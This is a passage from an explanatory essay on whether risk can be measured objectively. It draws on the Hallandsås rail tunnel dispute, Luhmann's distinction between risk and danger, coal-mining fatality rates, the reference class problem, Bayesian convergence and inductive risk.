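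Then wells on the ridge began to dry up. The quickest and cheapest remedy for the builders was to lower the groundwater temporarily to below the level of the tunnel. This would reduce the water the crews had to deal with, but it would also leave the people above with less for drinking and farming. Nearly 200 property owners complained. The court passed the application to the government, which never approved it.

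The builders therefore had to seal the rock. They tested more than 80 cement-based sealants, and in 1997 they began using a chemical grout called Rhoca Gil, which was thin enough to fill the fine cracks and strong enough to hold back the water. The manufacturer warned that it was poisonous, but nobody properly tested its effects on the environment before the crews used it. They injected 1,400 tonnes of it, containing roughly 140 tonnes of toxic acrylamide and a less toxic related compound.

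Workers complained of a smell that autumn, and Skanska took water samples. Acrylamide in the tunnel was several times over the limit. Cows that had drunk water seeping from the tunnel became paralysed and died. Fish died at a breeding facility. The chemicals also poisoned some tunnel workers and polluted 29 wells, and construction stopped.

### What each side would measure

For *Local Environment at Stake* (2004), Sjölander-Lindqvist did fieldwork between 1999 and 2003 among residents who lived above the tunnel. She interviewed them, walked the land and took photographs with them, and sat in on public meetings. She found that the tunnel had made residents feel more strongly that their livelihoods were fragile. She also found that groundwater was central to the dispute. In *Conflicting perspectives on water in a Swedish railway tunnel project* (2005), she contrasts the builders' technical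 understanding of the water with the residents' understanding, which came from living with it and included its symbolic meaning.

Boholm (2008), in *The Public Meeting as a Theatre of Dissent*, had also observed the public consultation meetings on the tunnel over several years. In the relational theory, the dispute comes out as an exchange of roles:

| | Builders | Residents |
|---|---|---|
| Risk object | The ridge's broken rock and its water | The tunnel, and later the grout |
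| Object at risk | The tunnel, its schedule and its budget | The ridge, its water and their farms |
| Relationship of risk | Water pours in or rock gives way, and work stops | Water drains out through the tunnel, or poison gets into it |
| What they would measure | Rock quality, litres leaking in per second, metres dug per week, cost | Water levels in wells, flow in streams, damage to crops and animals, chemicals in the water |

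The last row is inferred from the other three, but much of it matches what people argued about. A report could include all the builders' figures, accurately measured, and still give a farmer very little idea whether her well would run dry.

The two lists overlap in one place, because the water leaking into the tunnel is the water leaving the ridge. The court could therefore set a single limit in litres per second. But even this shared figure could be misleading. Lowering the groundwater below the tunnel would have given the crews less water to deal with but left the wells worse off. Rhoca Gil also looked promising when judged by leakage alone.

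The table also simplifies the dispute. The tunnel's supporters had environmental reasons too, as the 1985 study predicted less air pollution, less noise and fewer accidents with wildlife. The poisoned workers don't fit either column. They were helping to build the tunnel, but the grout threatened their health, and their complaints led Skanska to test the water.

The reversal seems to show only that there were two risks, not that nobody could measure the risk objectively. The builders feared that the ridge would wreck their project, and the residents feared that the project would drain the ridge. Both fears proved correct. According to Railway Gazette, work resumed in 2003 and the tunnel opened in December 2015, at a cost of 10.8 billion kronor in 2008 prices. The winning bid in 1992 had been 690 million kronor. The line's capacity rose from four trains an hour to 24.

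Measurements from the last stage of digging support the residents' side of the table. Mossmark, Klingberg Annertz and colleagues (2016), in *Hydrochemical impact of construction of the western section of the Hallandsås rail*, monitored three deep boreholes and several streams from spring 2011 to summer 2012. As the boring machine approached, the groundwater fell. Streams lost the groundwater that normally feeds them, and wetlands dried out enough for oxygen to get in, which released acid and sulphate. After crews sealed the tunnel with concrete rings, the water levels began to rise, but in October 2012 they were still below their original levels. The researchers expected the water's chemistry to take several years to recover.

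They also found that in two of the three boreholes the altered water had become more corrosive to steel, which affects how long a tunnel lasts. The tunnel had therefore changed the water in a way that threatened the tunnel itself. Even a single engineer who cared about both the ridge and the tunnel would have had to treat each as both a threat and a thing threatened, so the exchange of roles here doesn't depend on two groups having different interests.

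A builder and a farmer could accept all of these measurements and still have no figure for "the risk of the Hallandsås tunnel". To get one, somebody would have to decide how many dry wells are as bad as a month's delay, which can't be determined from borehole measurements.

Some arguments about measurement at Hallandsås were more ordinary. For a new environmental assessment in 2000, consultants estimated the fall in groundwater using two methods, and the results differed. One was a computer model calibrated only against drilled wells, which exaggerated the fall in some areas with clay soils. The other used measurements from dug wells. The Rail Administration left the second set of results out of the draft it sent round for comment, but put them back in the final version. Päiviö and Wallentinus report that the Rail Administration didn't want a discussion during the comment period, although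 the official reason was that the environmental monitoring team doubted the method.

Surprisingly, the results it left out were the more reassuring ones for at least some areas. The choice between the two methods affected the answer, but it was not a choice about what to value, because more measurements in more wells could have shown which method predicted the water levels better.

### Aspen and the Hoover Dam

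Boholm and Corvellec apply the same scheme to two American disputes. In Aspen, Colorado, federal officials wanted to clean up soil that old mines had contaminated with lead. They saw the lead as a threat to residents' health, but many residents thought the clean-up was the greater threat to their town. Like the air bag, the clean-up was a measure against one risk object that became a risk object itself.

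The other dispute was about a bridge to take traffic off the Hoover Dam. Highway planners worried about the road across the dam, while American Indian groups worried about what a bridge would do to a landscape they held sacred. The risks here are harder to measure than in the tunnel dispute. Planners can estimate how many crashes a bridge would prevent, but damage to a sacred place has no obvious unit, even if the people who hold it sacred agree that the damage is severe.

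To illustrate the theory, Boholm and Corvellec chose these three cases from published research and reinterpreted them. Like other case studies of disputes, these cases can't show how often roles reverse.

It is also hard to say what case would count against the theory. A town where everyone feared the same flood for the same reasons would fit it too. In this respect the theory is closer to a definition of risk than to a hypothesis about how people behave, so the better test may be whether it helps people notice something they would otherwise miss.

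### The new species as a risk

The later study of railway planning helps because Boholm watched people identify risks firsthand. From March 2007 to autumn 2008, she attended all 23 planning meetings for a stretch of new track south of the Swedish town of Trollhättan. The 2011 article, by contrast, relied on other people's descriptions for most of the disputes it discussed.

At the first meeting, about fifteen officials and consultants learned that a risk was the product of consequence and probability. They wrote the risks they could think of on sticky notes and stated what each would affect: time, economy, quality, the environment, the work environment, or trust among partners or third parties. The organisers compiled a list of 125 risks, which had shrunk to 86 by May. Each risk got a score from 1 to 5 for consequence and another for probability, so the product could range from 1 to 25.

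Along with obvious risks such as floods, landslides and a tunnel collapse, the planners listed the discovery of a new species of bird or plant, or of unknown archaeological remains. A botanist would be delighted to find a new plant, but the planners feared one because conservation law might then delay the railway. They gave such discoveries a 1 for probability and a 5 for consequence. The planners also saw local landowners as potential threats, because the owners had a legal right to compensation.

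The same list included a landslide into the river Slumpån that would cause an ecological disaster. In that entry the planners wanted to protect nature, while in the entry about the new species they wanted to protect the railway from it. They put nature in both roles on the same day without contradicting themselves, because the two entries describe different chains of events.

The meetings also show how identifying risks was linked to acting on them. One participant asked whether heavy rain counted, given that the Rail Administration couldn't influence it. An official replied that they should concentrate on what the planning could influence. This is sensible for a project team, but it means that the list leaves out some threats for reasons unrelated to their size. On another occasion the group gave a technical problem a consequence score of 3, and someone remarked that this score "does not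 lead to any action". If the group chose the score partly for that reason, it decided what to do before making the assessment that was supposed to inform that decision. Boholm and Corvellec conclude that the planners did not identify risks independently of managing them, although the Red Book recommended keeping the two separate.

The scores were rough. The project leader called risk estimates "very subjective". When the group discussed the landslide into the Slumpån, nobody knew how probable it was, and they settled on 3. An expert proposed a probability of 5 for a bridge and 2 for a tunnel, and no one objected.

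This is weak evidence that risk can't be measured, because much of the trouble came from missing data. The Rail Administration could have counted how many of its earlier tunnels had collapsed. Even with good data, Kaplan and Garrick's objection to multiplying likelihood by severity would still apply, because the unlikely but serious discovery of a new species gets the same score, 5, as a trivial nuisance that is almost certain.

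Boholm and Corvellec draw the stronger conclusion that people who look for risks start from what they value and then identify threats to it. The planners' lists fit this fairly well, since most entries concerned delay, extra cost or poor quality. But in the exercise, participants wrote down a threat first and then said what it would affect. They may already have had the schedule and the budget in mind, as Boholm and Corvellec believe, but we can't tell from the notes. A planner who remembered a flooded site from an earlier job might well have thought of the flood first.

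Their practical advice doesn't depend on the order. They suggest that anyone who identifies risks should ask what they are treating as valuable, why, and where that judgment comes from. If the planners had asked this about the rare bird, they might have noticed that they had listed it only as a threat to the timetable and left out what the railway would do to the bird. That question belonged in the project's environmental assessment, a separate document.

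Kusche cites the 2011 article for the impossibility claim. In the 2015 report, Boholm and Corvellec write that people who work on risk can use objective measures of threats, "but only after a value at stake has been identified". This is close to the weak reading of that claim, on which people can measure quite a lot once they have chosen the object at risk.

### Shared threats and mixed blessings

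At Hallandsås the two sides mostly feared different things. People can also fear the same thing but want to protect different things from it. Lange and von Scheve (2022), in *Risk Entanglement in the Finance-State Nexus*, studied how finance and the state deal with each other's risks after crises such as the European debt crisis, Brexit and Covid-19. The two sociologists developed the idea further in 2023, using 68 interviews and fieldwork in German finance and government.

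They use the term risk entanglement for cases where at least two parties refer to a common risk object but each has its own object at risk. Suppose a large bank is close to failing. Its investors fear for their capital, and the finance ministry fears for the public budget and perhaps for the government's survival. Both want to know how likely the bank is to fail and could share that estimate, but they would need separate estimates of the damage. If the ministry rescues the bank with public money, the investors' risk falls and the ministry's may rise, so each party also has to assess what the other is likely to do.

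Lange and von Scheve argue that risk then connects people as well as things. After 1997, Rhoca Gil connected people in a similar way. Residents feared for their wells, and the Rail Administration had reason to fear for its reputation and schedule. Both had a reason to test the water, although they would not have agreed on how much contamination was too much.

Insurers complicate the scheme in a different way, because the same risk object is a source of both harm and benefit to them. *Managing Risk as a Duality of Harm and Benefit* (Bednarek, Chalkias and Jarzabkowski, 2021) examines this duality in the global insurance industry. A house on a hurricane coast can cost its insurer a great deal of money, but it is also the reason the owner pays a premium. An insurer that refused to cover any such house would avoid the hurricane losses but lose the premiums.

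The relational theory has a place for the threat and the thing threatened, but no obvious place for the income a threat can bring. An insurer has to count that income. If it expects to pay an average of $800 a year in claims on a house, it has a reason to take on the risk if it can charge $1,000 and a reason to refuse if it can charge only $700, even though a hurricane is equally likely in both cases.

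## Is a harm the same risk for those who decide and those who are affected?

An insurer can refuse to cover a house on a hurricane coast, but people who live beside a chemical plant can rarely refuse the plant. Niklas Luhmann thought this difference was important enough to include in his definition of risk.

For Luhmann, a possible harm is a risk to those who attribute it to their own decision and a danger to those who attribute it to anything else, such as the weather or another person's decision. A woman who lends her savings to a friend runs a risk of losing them. Her children, who had no say in the loan, face a danger of losing their inheritance.

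Luhmann thought no decision was completely safe, so he dropped the usual contrast between risk and safety. Someone who keeps her savings in cash avoids a stock-market crash but may miss years of gains. Doing nothing doesn't avoid risk either, because other people can say afterwards that she should have acted and treat her inaction as a decision. They can do this whether or not she foresaw the harm.

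Merkelsen (2011) points out in *The Expert-lay Controversy in Risk Research and Management* that "risk" and "danger" in this sense describe points of view, not types of people. Once the woman has handed over the money, she can do little except wait, so she too faces a danger. People can also change what they attribute a harm to. A family in an earthquake zone may see earthquakes as a natural danger until someone asks why they never moved, which attributes the harm to their decision to stay.

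People disagree about what to attribute a harm to. Iguchi's *Risk Sociology and the Fukushima Nuclear Disaster* applies Luhmann's idea of an "attribution conflict" to the dispute over who or what caused the 2011 nuclear accident in Japan. Someone who blames the tsunami treats the accident as a danger that came from outside, while someone who blames the people who built and protected the plant treats it as the result of a risk those people took.

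The sociologist Eugene Rosa objected that ordinary English does not separate risk from danger as Luhmann does, since dictionaries define each word in terms of the other. Merkelsen checked this against sentences about one of Rosa's own examples, a couple standing under a boulder that might fall. The couple can be "exposed to a risk" or "exposed to a danger", and the two phrases mean the same. But if they stand there on purpose, they "take a risk", and English speakers don't say "take a danger". So English usage supports Luhmann only in part, because it links risk to decisions but people who decided nothing can also be "exposed to a risk". His definition is therefore partly a stipulation, though this does little damage to his argument, which he could restate without either word.

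### The factory owner and the neighbour

Suppose a factory stores chlorine near a hundred houses. The owner thinks the chance of a serious leak is one in 10,000 per year, and a neighbour thinks it is one in 100. They hire an engineer they both trust. She studies the records of similar tanks and estimates one in 1,000, and both accept her figure.

This settles a real disagreement. If the engineer had found that the gas couldn't reach the houses, it might have ended the whole dispute, since the neighbour would have had nothing left to object to.

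But suppose a leak would cost the owner $20 million and do $300,000 of damage to each house, and the owner doesn't have to pay for the houses. His expected loss is $20,000 a year, which he can easily bear if the factory makes $1 million. The neighbour's expected loss is only $300 a year, but she gets nothing in return. They can disagree about whether the factory should be there without either being wrong about the probability.

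The engineer adds that a second valve would halve the chance of a leak and cost $15,000 a year. It would save the owner $10,000 a year on average, so he has no financial reason to buy it. It would also save the hundred households a total of $15,000 a year, so it is worth buying, counting everybody's losses. Before the report, it was hard to blame the owner for lacking a valve that nobody had thought of. Now going without it is his decision, so the extra information has given the two sides something new to argue about.

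So far this is a familiar problem of one person's choices imposing costs on others, and the law could largely fix it. If a court made the owner liable for the houses, the valve would save him $25,000 a year and he would buy it. Suppose he also pays each household $1,000 a year. On average, the neighbour is now better off with the factory than without it, yet she may still object that nobody asked her.

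Luhmann's distinction isolates this last objection. A safety report can't resolve it, because the report changes what the two of them know about the tank but not who decided to put it there. A vote might resolve it, because if the households could veto the factory and accepted it for $1,000 a year, a leak would partly result from their own decision, at least for those who voted in favour.

The owner could also try to shift the attribution without a vote, by pointing out that the neighbour bought her house after the factory opened. She might reply that she couldn't afford to live anywhere else, and more data about chlorine tanks would not settle that disagreement.

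Information may still end some conflicts of this kind. If the engineer had put the chance of a leak at one in a billion, the owner would still have made the decision, but few neighbours would have bothered to complain. Agreed figures also let the two sides bargain over how much protection to buy, when they might otherwise have fought only over whether to close the factory.

### Three changes to the relational theory

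In Boholm and Corvellec's terms, the chlorine tank is the risk object, the house is the object at risk, and the leak links them. The tank's owner could accept this whole description, so it leaves out much of what divides him from the neighbour.

In 2018, the theologian Mikkel Gabriel Christoffersen tried to fill gaps of this kind. His University of Copenhagen staff profile lists a 2017 doctorate on "Living with Risk and Danger". He thinks the relational theory has ethical as well as sociological implications, and *Risk, Danger, and Trust* proposes three amendments to it.

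Christoffersen argues that some threatening relationships are dangerous rather than risky, and accordingly renames the theory a "Relational Theory of Risk and Danger". If "danger" has Luhmann's meaning, the theory can now describe the same tank as a risk to the owner and a danger to the neighbour.

He also asks whether a harm originates in the injured party or in the external environment, and he thinks this question helps to explain social conflicts over risk. Suppose a small leak from the factory makes a child with asthma ill. The owner may blame the asthma, since the other children were fine, while the parents blame the chlorine. A similar question about exhaustion arose in the fatigue programme for American sailors.

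Where a harm comes from is a separate question from who decided. The asthma is inside the child, but neither the child nor anyone else chose it. Doctors can investigate part of this dispute by comparing children with and without asthma, both near the factory and far from it. They may well find that the child would have stayed healthy without the asthma, and also without the leak. Both sides would then have named a cause, and they would still have to argue about who should act.

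Christoffersen's remaining amendment is that someone who sees an object as a threat will exclude it only if they choose to distrust it. Identifying a risk therefore doesn't commit anyone to getting rid of its source. A family may know that its dog could bite a visitor. They might shut the dog in the yard if they distrust it, but they will probably leave it on the rug if they trust it.

### Do people choose to trust?

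The word "choose" in this amendment is doubtful. Nickel and Vaesen (2012), in *Risk and Trust*, distinguish three conceptions of trust. The first, which goes back to Thomas Hobbes, treats trust as assessing how people are likely to behave and judging that cooperation is worth it. In the second, people rely on each other out of habit or for social or moral reasons instead of making that calculation. The third treats trust as an attitude with moral weight. Only the Hobbesian conception much resembles a decision about a risk.

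Frederiksen (2014), in *Trust in the face of uncertainty*, compared the idea of trust as a decision with that of trust as an alternative to risk. In 2009 and 2010 he interviewed 19 people in Denmark, aged 23 to 72, for 90 to 120 minutes each. He recruited people from very different backgrounds through a school, a social services department, a homeless shelter and acquaintances. He asked them to compare how they trusted friends, relatives, colleagues and strangers. He avoided asking why they trusted someone, because people feel they have to produce a reason to avoid seeming naive.

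One of them, Yvonne, had run out of petrol. A man stopped and offered to drive her to a petrol station and back, and she got in while her friend stayed with the car. She started to think about what might happen only once she was sitting beside him. Frederiksen notes that she knew no more about the driver than she had a minute earlier. But she had begun to examine her decision and imagine regretting it, which is close to Luhmann's account of seeing something as a risk.

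Jack would not lend his car to his daughter, citing the way she drove, the fines and the likely damage. He raised no such concerns about his son, whom he trusted "a hundred percent". The son may be the better driver, but Jack offered no evidence of it.

Leon had lent his brother 60,000 euros and agreed that his brother need not repay it until he was back on his feet. It would be all right if the money never came. Frederiksen interprets this as turning a loan into something like a gift, so that Leon could not later blame himself for a bad decision. The chance of repayment was presumably no higher than before, but Leon no longer counted losing the money as a failure.

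Frederiksen concludes that trust and risk are different ways of experiencing uncertainty, and that trust has already ended once someone starts to weigh whether another person deserves it. His interviewees described deciding *not* to trust, but rarely described deciding to trust, except with people very close to them. Carol, for example, expected her brothers to break agreements and not to repay her, and accepted this in advance because she valued them more than the money. Frederiksen calls this accepting vulnerability, not trust in the ordinary sense.

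These interviews support Christoffersen's point that people can live with something that could harm them without excluding it, but they count against the suggestion that people usually choose to do so. The evidence is limited, because 19 people can't represent a country and memories of trusting someone may leave out passing doubts. Frederiksen also studied only trust between individuals, so the findings don't cover the neighbour's attitude to a chemical company, and warned that trust in institutions and experts is probably different.

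A company's interests can give people good reason to distrust it. In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) imagine a health insurer that uses an AI system, certified by independent agencies, to estimate how likely customers are to fall ill, and raises their premiums accordingly. They argue that a customer may still reasonably distrust the system because the insurer makes more money if the estimates are too high. This holds even if the estimates are accurate, since the customer may have no way of knowing that. Distrust can also be selective. The neighbour, for example, could trust the engineer's arithmetic but distrust the owner's promise to maintain the valves.

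### What standing changes and what it doesn't

Yvonne's driver did not become more likely to hurt her when she began to worry. Likewise, a chlorine tank is no more likely to leak because the neighbour had no say in it. If tanks of this type leak about once every thousand years of operation, the engineer's figure is well calibrated for both the owner and the neighbour.

There is one way in which the owner and the neighbour could reasonably arrive at different probabilities. The engineer's figure assumes that the owner maintains the tank. He knows whether he intends to, and the neighbour doesn't. Suppose she thinks there is a one in ten chance that he will neglect it, and that neglect would raise the chance of a leak to one in 100 per year. Her overall probability is then

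$$0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.0019$$

or about one in 530, nearly twice the engineer's figure. But this difference comes from what she knows about the owner, and unannounced inspections could reduce it. If she knew everything he knew, her lack of a say in the matter would give her no further reason to change the number.

Luhmann's distinction therefore gives some reason to doubt that anyone could measure a risk, including how acceptable it is, in a way that holds from every point of view, but little reason to doubt that probabilities can be measured. Luhmann himself went further and denied that "risk" and "danger" name facts that people can simply be right or wrong about.

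That seems too strong for easy cases. A village can be upstream of one town and downstream of another, and anyone can check this on a map. Likewise, if the owner applied for the permit and the neighbours had no vote, it is a fact that he decided and they didn't. Luhmann's view is more plausible for a neighbour who bought her house later, or an owner who failed to fit a valve. Whether the harm results from their decisions depends on what they could reasonably have done instead, which is partly a moral question.

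An assessor could record much of this by adding columns to Kaplan and Garrick's table for who would suffer the damage and whether they had agreed to the activity. The probabilities would stay the same, but an official could then see that two factories with identical risk curves differ, because one endangers mainly its owner and the other mainly people who never agreed to it. The official would still have to make a value judgement about how much worse that makes the second factory.

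## Why can more data not settle how large a risk is?

The engineer in the chlorine example settled a disagreement by looking up how often similar tanks had leaked. More records could have made her estimate more precise, but she could not have used them to decide whether to report leaks per year or per tonne of chlorine, which tanks counted as similar, or how sure she had to be before calling this tank unsafe. Researchers have turned each of these questions into an argument against objective measurement. All of the arguments contain some truth, though some prove less than their supporters think.

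### Deaths per ton and deaths per miner

Paul Slovic, an American psychologist who studies how people judge hazards, argued in 1999 that danger is real but risk is socially constructed. One of his examples was coal mining, taken from Richard Wilson and Edmund Crouch's 1982 book on risk and benefit. Kunreuther and Slovic had already used it in *Science, Values, and Risk* (1997), writing that between 1950 and 1970 coal mines became much less risky as measured by accidental deaths per ton of coal, but "marginally riskier" as measured by deaths per employee.

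They quote no figures, but American records make the claim easy to check. MSHA's *Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025*, a table from the federal mine-safety agency, lists 643 deaths among 483,239 miners in 1950 and 260 among 144,480 in 1970. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Coal Production, Selected Years, 1949-2011* puts output at 560.4 million short tons in 1950 and 612.7 million in 1970. Dividing one by the other gives:

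| | 1950 | 1970 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 643 | 260 | −60% |
| Deaths per million tons | 1.15 | 0.42 | −63% |
| Deaths per 1,000 miners | 1.33 | 1.80 | +35% |

The two rates moved in opposite directions because the average miner's output rose from about 1,160 tons in 1950 to 4,240 in 1970. Each ton took far fewer miners to produce, so fewer people were exposed to the dangers of working underground.

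An increase of 35% is more than marginal, but it depends heavily on the choice of years. Between 1951 and 1971, the death rate per miner fell from 1.78 to 1.27 per 1,000. The rate varies a lot from year to year because one explosion can kill dozens of people. Its five-year average was almost the same around 1950 (1.54) and around 1970 (1.55). The fall in deaths per ton depends much less on the choice of years, because the rate declined fairly steadily from 1.22 per million tons in 1949 to 0.24 in 1975.

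So more data did settle something here, because it showed that a miner's job had not really become more dangerous. But it didn't settle whether coal mining had become safer. Kunreuther and Slovic suggest that deaths per ton is the better measure for a country that needs a certain amount of coal, and deaths per worker for a labour leader. A minister who wanted 600 million tons would have expected about 690 deaths at the 1950 rate and 255 at the 1970 rate. A young man planning to spend thirty years in the mines had roughly a one in 22 chance of dying in an accident at either period's average rate. Neither figure includes miners who died of black lung, the disease caused by breathing coal dust. (People who test AI systems have a similar choice of denominators.)

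One could reply that each of these figures is a matter of fact. A mine owner and a union leader both have to accept that there were 0.42 accidental deaths per million tons in 1970. Like deaths per flight and deaths per kilometre, the two rates measure different things, so they don't contradict each other.

This reply seems right but limited. "How risky is coal mining?" is an incomplete question, and once it is completed, the records usually contain the answer. In some comparisons, how it is completed hardly matters. *Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety* describes British road travel as much more dangerous than rail "by every measure". Roughly 2,000 people a year were dying in cars, compared with about six passengers in railway accidents. But around 275 people a year died on the railways, most of them suicides and trespassers. Excluding suicides and trespassers makes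 sense for someone choosing how to travel, but less sense for someone deciding where to build fences.

### Adding up different harms

The reply works less well when people need a single ranking of hazards that cause different kinds of harm. In 1984 Baruch Fischhoff, Stephen Watson and Chris Hope compared the risks of six energy technologies and found that the ranking depended on how they defined risk. They called choosing a definition a political act because it expresses how much those choosing care about each kind of harm.

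Suppose that, for the same amount of electricity, technology A kills ten workers and two members of the public, while technology B kills two workers and six members of the public. If all deaths count equally, A scores 12 and B scores 8, so A is riskier. But workers are paid to accept some danger and the public isn't, so someone might count each public death as three. Then A scores 16 and B scores 20, so B is riskier, even though the death counts haven't changed.

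Once the weights are fixed, the scores are still a matter of arithmetic. The ranking flips at the point where a public death counts twice as much as a worker's. If one person counts a public death as three times a worker's and another as ten times, they disagree about values but can both agree that B is riskier. If B killed more workers *and* more members of the public than A, it would score as riskier under any positive weights. Fischhoff and his colleagues wanted people to make such comparisons by choosing the weights openly and systematically.

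Counting more deaths cannot show which weight is right. A survey could establish what weights most people would choose, and that might be a good reason for a government to adopt them. But the survey would be evidence about people's values, and someone who rejected the majority's weights wouldn't be making a factual mistake about power stations.

Someone must also decide which options and hazards to assess. According to a National Academies report, comparisons of coal and nuclear power in the 1970s left out the option of slowing growth in energy demand. The report also discusses whether assessors should treat the hazard as dioxins or as the thousands of chlorine compounds to which they belong. Choosing between BPA and all bisphenols is the same kind of decision.

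Kunreuther and Slovic add that how people present a figure affects what others do with it. In one experiment, people imagined having lung cancer and chose between surgery and radiation. Some read that 68% of surgery patients were alive after a year, and others that 32% had died. The share who chose radiation was 44% with one wording and 18% with the other, and the wording affected doctors as much as everyone else. This is poor evidence that the size of a risk is subjective, because anyone can get from 68% to 32% by subtraction. Converting deaths per ton into deaths per miner, by contrast, requires knowing how much each miner produces.

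### The chance for one particular case

A death rate describes a group, but people usually want to know about one case, such as the tank next to their house. To get a probability for that case, an assessor has to choose a reference class, a group of similar cases whose rate she can use. Every case belongs to many groups, and their rates often differ.

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, discuss a puzzle about a rodeo where only ten of the 1,000 people present paid and the rest sneaked in. Ten are boy scouts, nine of whom paid, and three are Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The probability that he sneaked in is 99% if he is treated as a member of the crowd, 10% if as a scout and 33% if as a Canadian. The first figure is easy to set aside because it ignores what else we know about him. Choosing between the other two is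 much harder because neither group contains the other, and the only group that uses both facts consists of Alfred alone.

Taken literally, this version of the puzzle has a solution. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, which makes eleven, but only ten people paid in total, so one of them must be both a scout and a Canadian. That can only be Alfred, so he paid. If 20 people had paid, these counts would not show whether Alfred was one of them.

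The same thing can happen with a chlorine tank. Suppose tanks of this model leak once in 1,000 years, but tanks along this stretch of coast leak once in 200 years because salt air corrodes the valves. No other tank of this model is on the coast. The neighbour's expected loss is $300 a year by the first rate, as before, but $1,500 by the second. Another decade of records from the same two groups would make both rates more precise, but she would still have to choose between them.

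Some reference classes are clearly better than others. Roth and Tolbert recount how a white woman at a Washington club ordered the historian John Hope Franklin, a black member, to fetch her coat. Most of the attendants were black and few of the members were, so she seems to have judged him by his race. But all the attendants wore uniforms, so she should have looked at his clothes. Similarly, an engineer could put a valve of the right model in salty air for a year and see how fast it corrodes, and the result could make one class look much more relevant than another.

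It won't always leave exactly one class, though. The philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed using a class that is homogeneous, meaning that no further division would change the rate. An assessor wants such a class, but Roth and Tolbert point out that nobody could confirm with a finite amount of data that a class is homogeneous, since there are always more ways to divide it.

In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that this problem affects the other main interpretations of probability as well as the frequency one. If a probability is a degree of belief, for example, the neighbour still has to decide which facts about the tank should guide her belief. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) likewise concludes that treating probabilities as degrees of belief doesn't remove the difficulty, because people still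 need to know which objective considerations should constrain those beliefs.

Hájek suggested treating all probabilities as conditional. "One in 1,000, given that it is this model" and "one in 200, given that it is on this coast" can then both be true. This removes the contradiction, much as specifying the denominator did for coal. But to decide whether to move house, the neighbour still needs to know which of the two to act on.

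### When evidence brings opinions together

Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief that people should revise as evidence comes in, are more optimistic. They argue that even if two people start with very different opinions, their opinions should converge as they keep learning from the same evidence.

Suppose two engineers are estimating how often a type of pump fails. The optimist starts at 1% a year and the pessimist at 10%, and each holds the opinion about as firmly as if it came from 100 years of running such a pump. To update, each adds the real failures to the imaginary ones and divides by the total number of years:

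| Evidence | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 10% |
| 10 pump-years, no failures | 0.9% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 pump-years, 20 failures | 1.9% | 2.7% |
| 10,000 pump-years, 200 failures | 2.0% | 2.1% |

By the last row, it makes almost no practical difference whom a factory hires. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general version of this result in 1962. Their theorem requires that neither person has ruled out something the other considers possible. If the optimist had been completely certain that the pumps never fail, he could not have used Bayes's rule to revise that opinion when one did.

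They also have to agree about what the evidence means. Suppose the pessimist is convinced that the manufacturer reports only half of all failures. After 10,000 pump-years and 200 reported failures, he would put the true rate at about 4%. The two engineers would agree on how many failures the manufacturer will report next year, but not on how many pumps will fail. More reports from the manufacturer won't settle that disagreement, though an independent inspection might.

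Finally, there has to be enough evidence. With a new technology, the engineers are usually in the second row of the table, where their two estimates are still ten times apart. The theorem applies to the long run and gives no date by which they must agree. Even in the last row, they have agreed only on a rate for that type of pump. If this particular pump stands in salt air, they face the neighbour's problem again.

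Roth and Tolbert have a different reply for cases where someone makes many predictions at once. Suppose a hospital has two models that predict which patients will be readmitted within twelve weeks. Both have passed every test so far, but they often disagree. The hospital can pick out the patients to whom the first model gives much lower probabilities, say 10% on average where the second gives 30%, and count how many are readmitted. If 28% are, the first model was badly wrong about this group. Whatever the actual rate, it will differ from at least one of the two predictions by ten percentage points or more. The hospital then corrects the model that failed and looks for another group on which the two disagree.

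Each correction makes a model more accurate, so the process has to end. Roth and Tolbert estimate that about 34,000 records would be enough to bring two fairly good models within five percentage points of each other on 95% of patients. This is an important limit on the reference class argument, because insurers and hospitals can't end up with two equally well-supported models that disagree about most people. But Roth and Tolbert don't claim to have found the correct probability for any one patient. Their method also needs thousands of cases from the same population, so it can't be used for a kind of reactor that hasn't been built.

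### How sure is sure enough?

In 1953 the American philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to make value judgements in their role as scientists. He reasoned that scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be, he argued, depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought we should demand much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers use the term "inductive risk" for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, together with the consequences of each error.

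The argument can be made exact with a little decision theory. Let $p$ be the probability that a hazard is real. Acting against a hazard that isn't real is a false alarm, with cost $C_F$, and ignoring one that is real is a miss, with cost $C_M$. (Both are extra costs compared with having decided correctly.) The expected cost of acting is $(1-p)C_F$, and the expected cost of not acting is $pC_M$. Acting is cheaper when

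$$(1-p)\,C_F < p\,C_M, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > p^* = \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to recall a toy that may be poisonous. She counts a needless recall as a loss of 1 and leaving a poisonous toy on sale as a loss of 99, so she recalls the toy if the chance that it is poisonous is above 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. The manufacturer would go bankrupt after a recall and wouldn't have to pay for most of the injuries, so he reverses the two losses, and his threshold is 99%. Suppose both believe there is a 5% chance that the toy is poisonous. For the regulator, the expected loss is 0.95 from a recall and 4.95 from doing nothing, so she recalls it. For the manufacturer, the figures are 94.05 and 0.05, so he leaves it on sale. The Canadian and Australian regulators could in principle have disagreed about BPA in this way, with the same probability in mind but different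 views of which mistake was worse.

More data can end this sort of disagreement. If new tests put the probability above 99%, even the manufacturer should want a recall, and if they put it below 1%, the regulator should drop the matter. So Kunreuther and Slovic are too pessimistic when they write that addressing risk controversies with more science "is likely to exacerbate conflict", if they mean this as a general rule. Their claim that technical analysis can't remove value conflicts holds up better, because the manufacturer and the regulator will disagree at any probability between 1% and 99%. Waiting for better tests doesn't avoid the judgement either, since children will be playing with the toy in the meantime.

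### Can scientists just report the probability?

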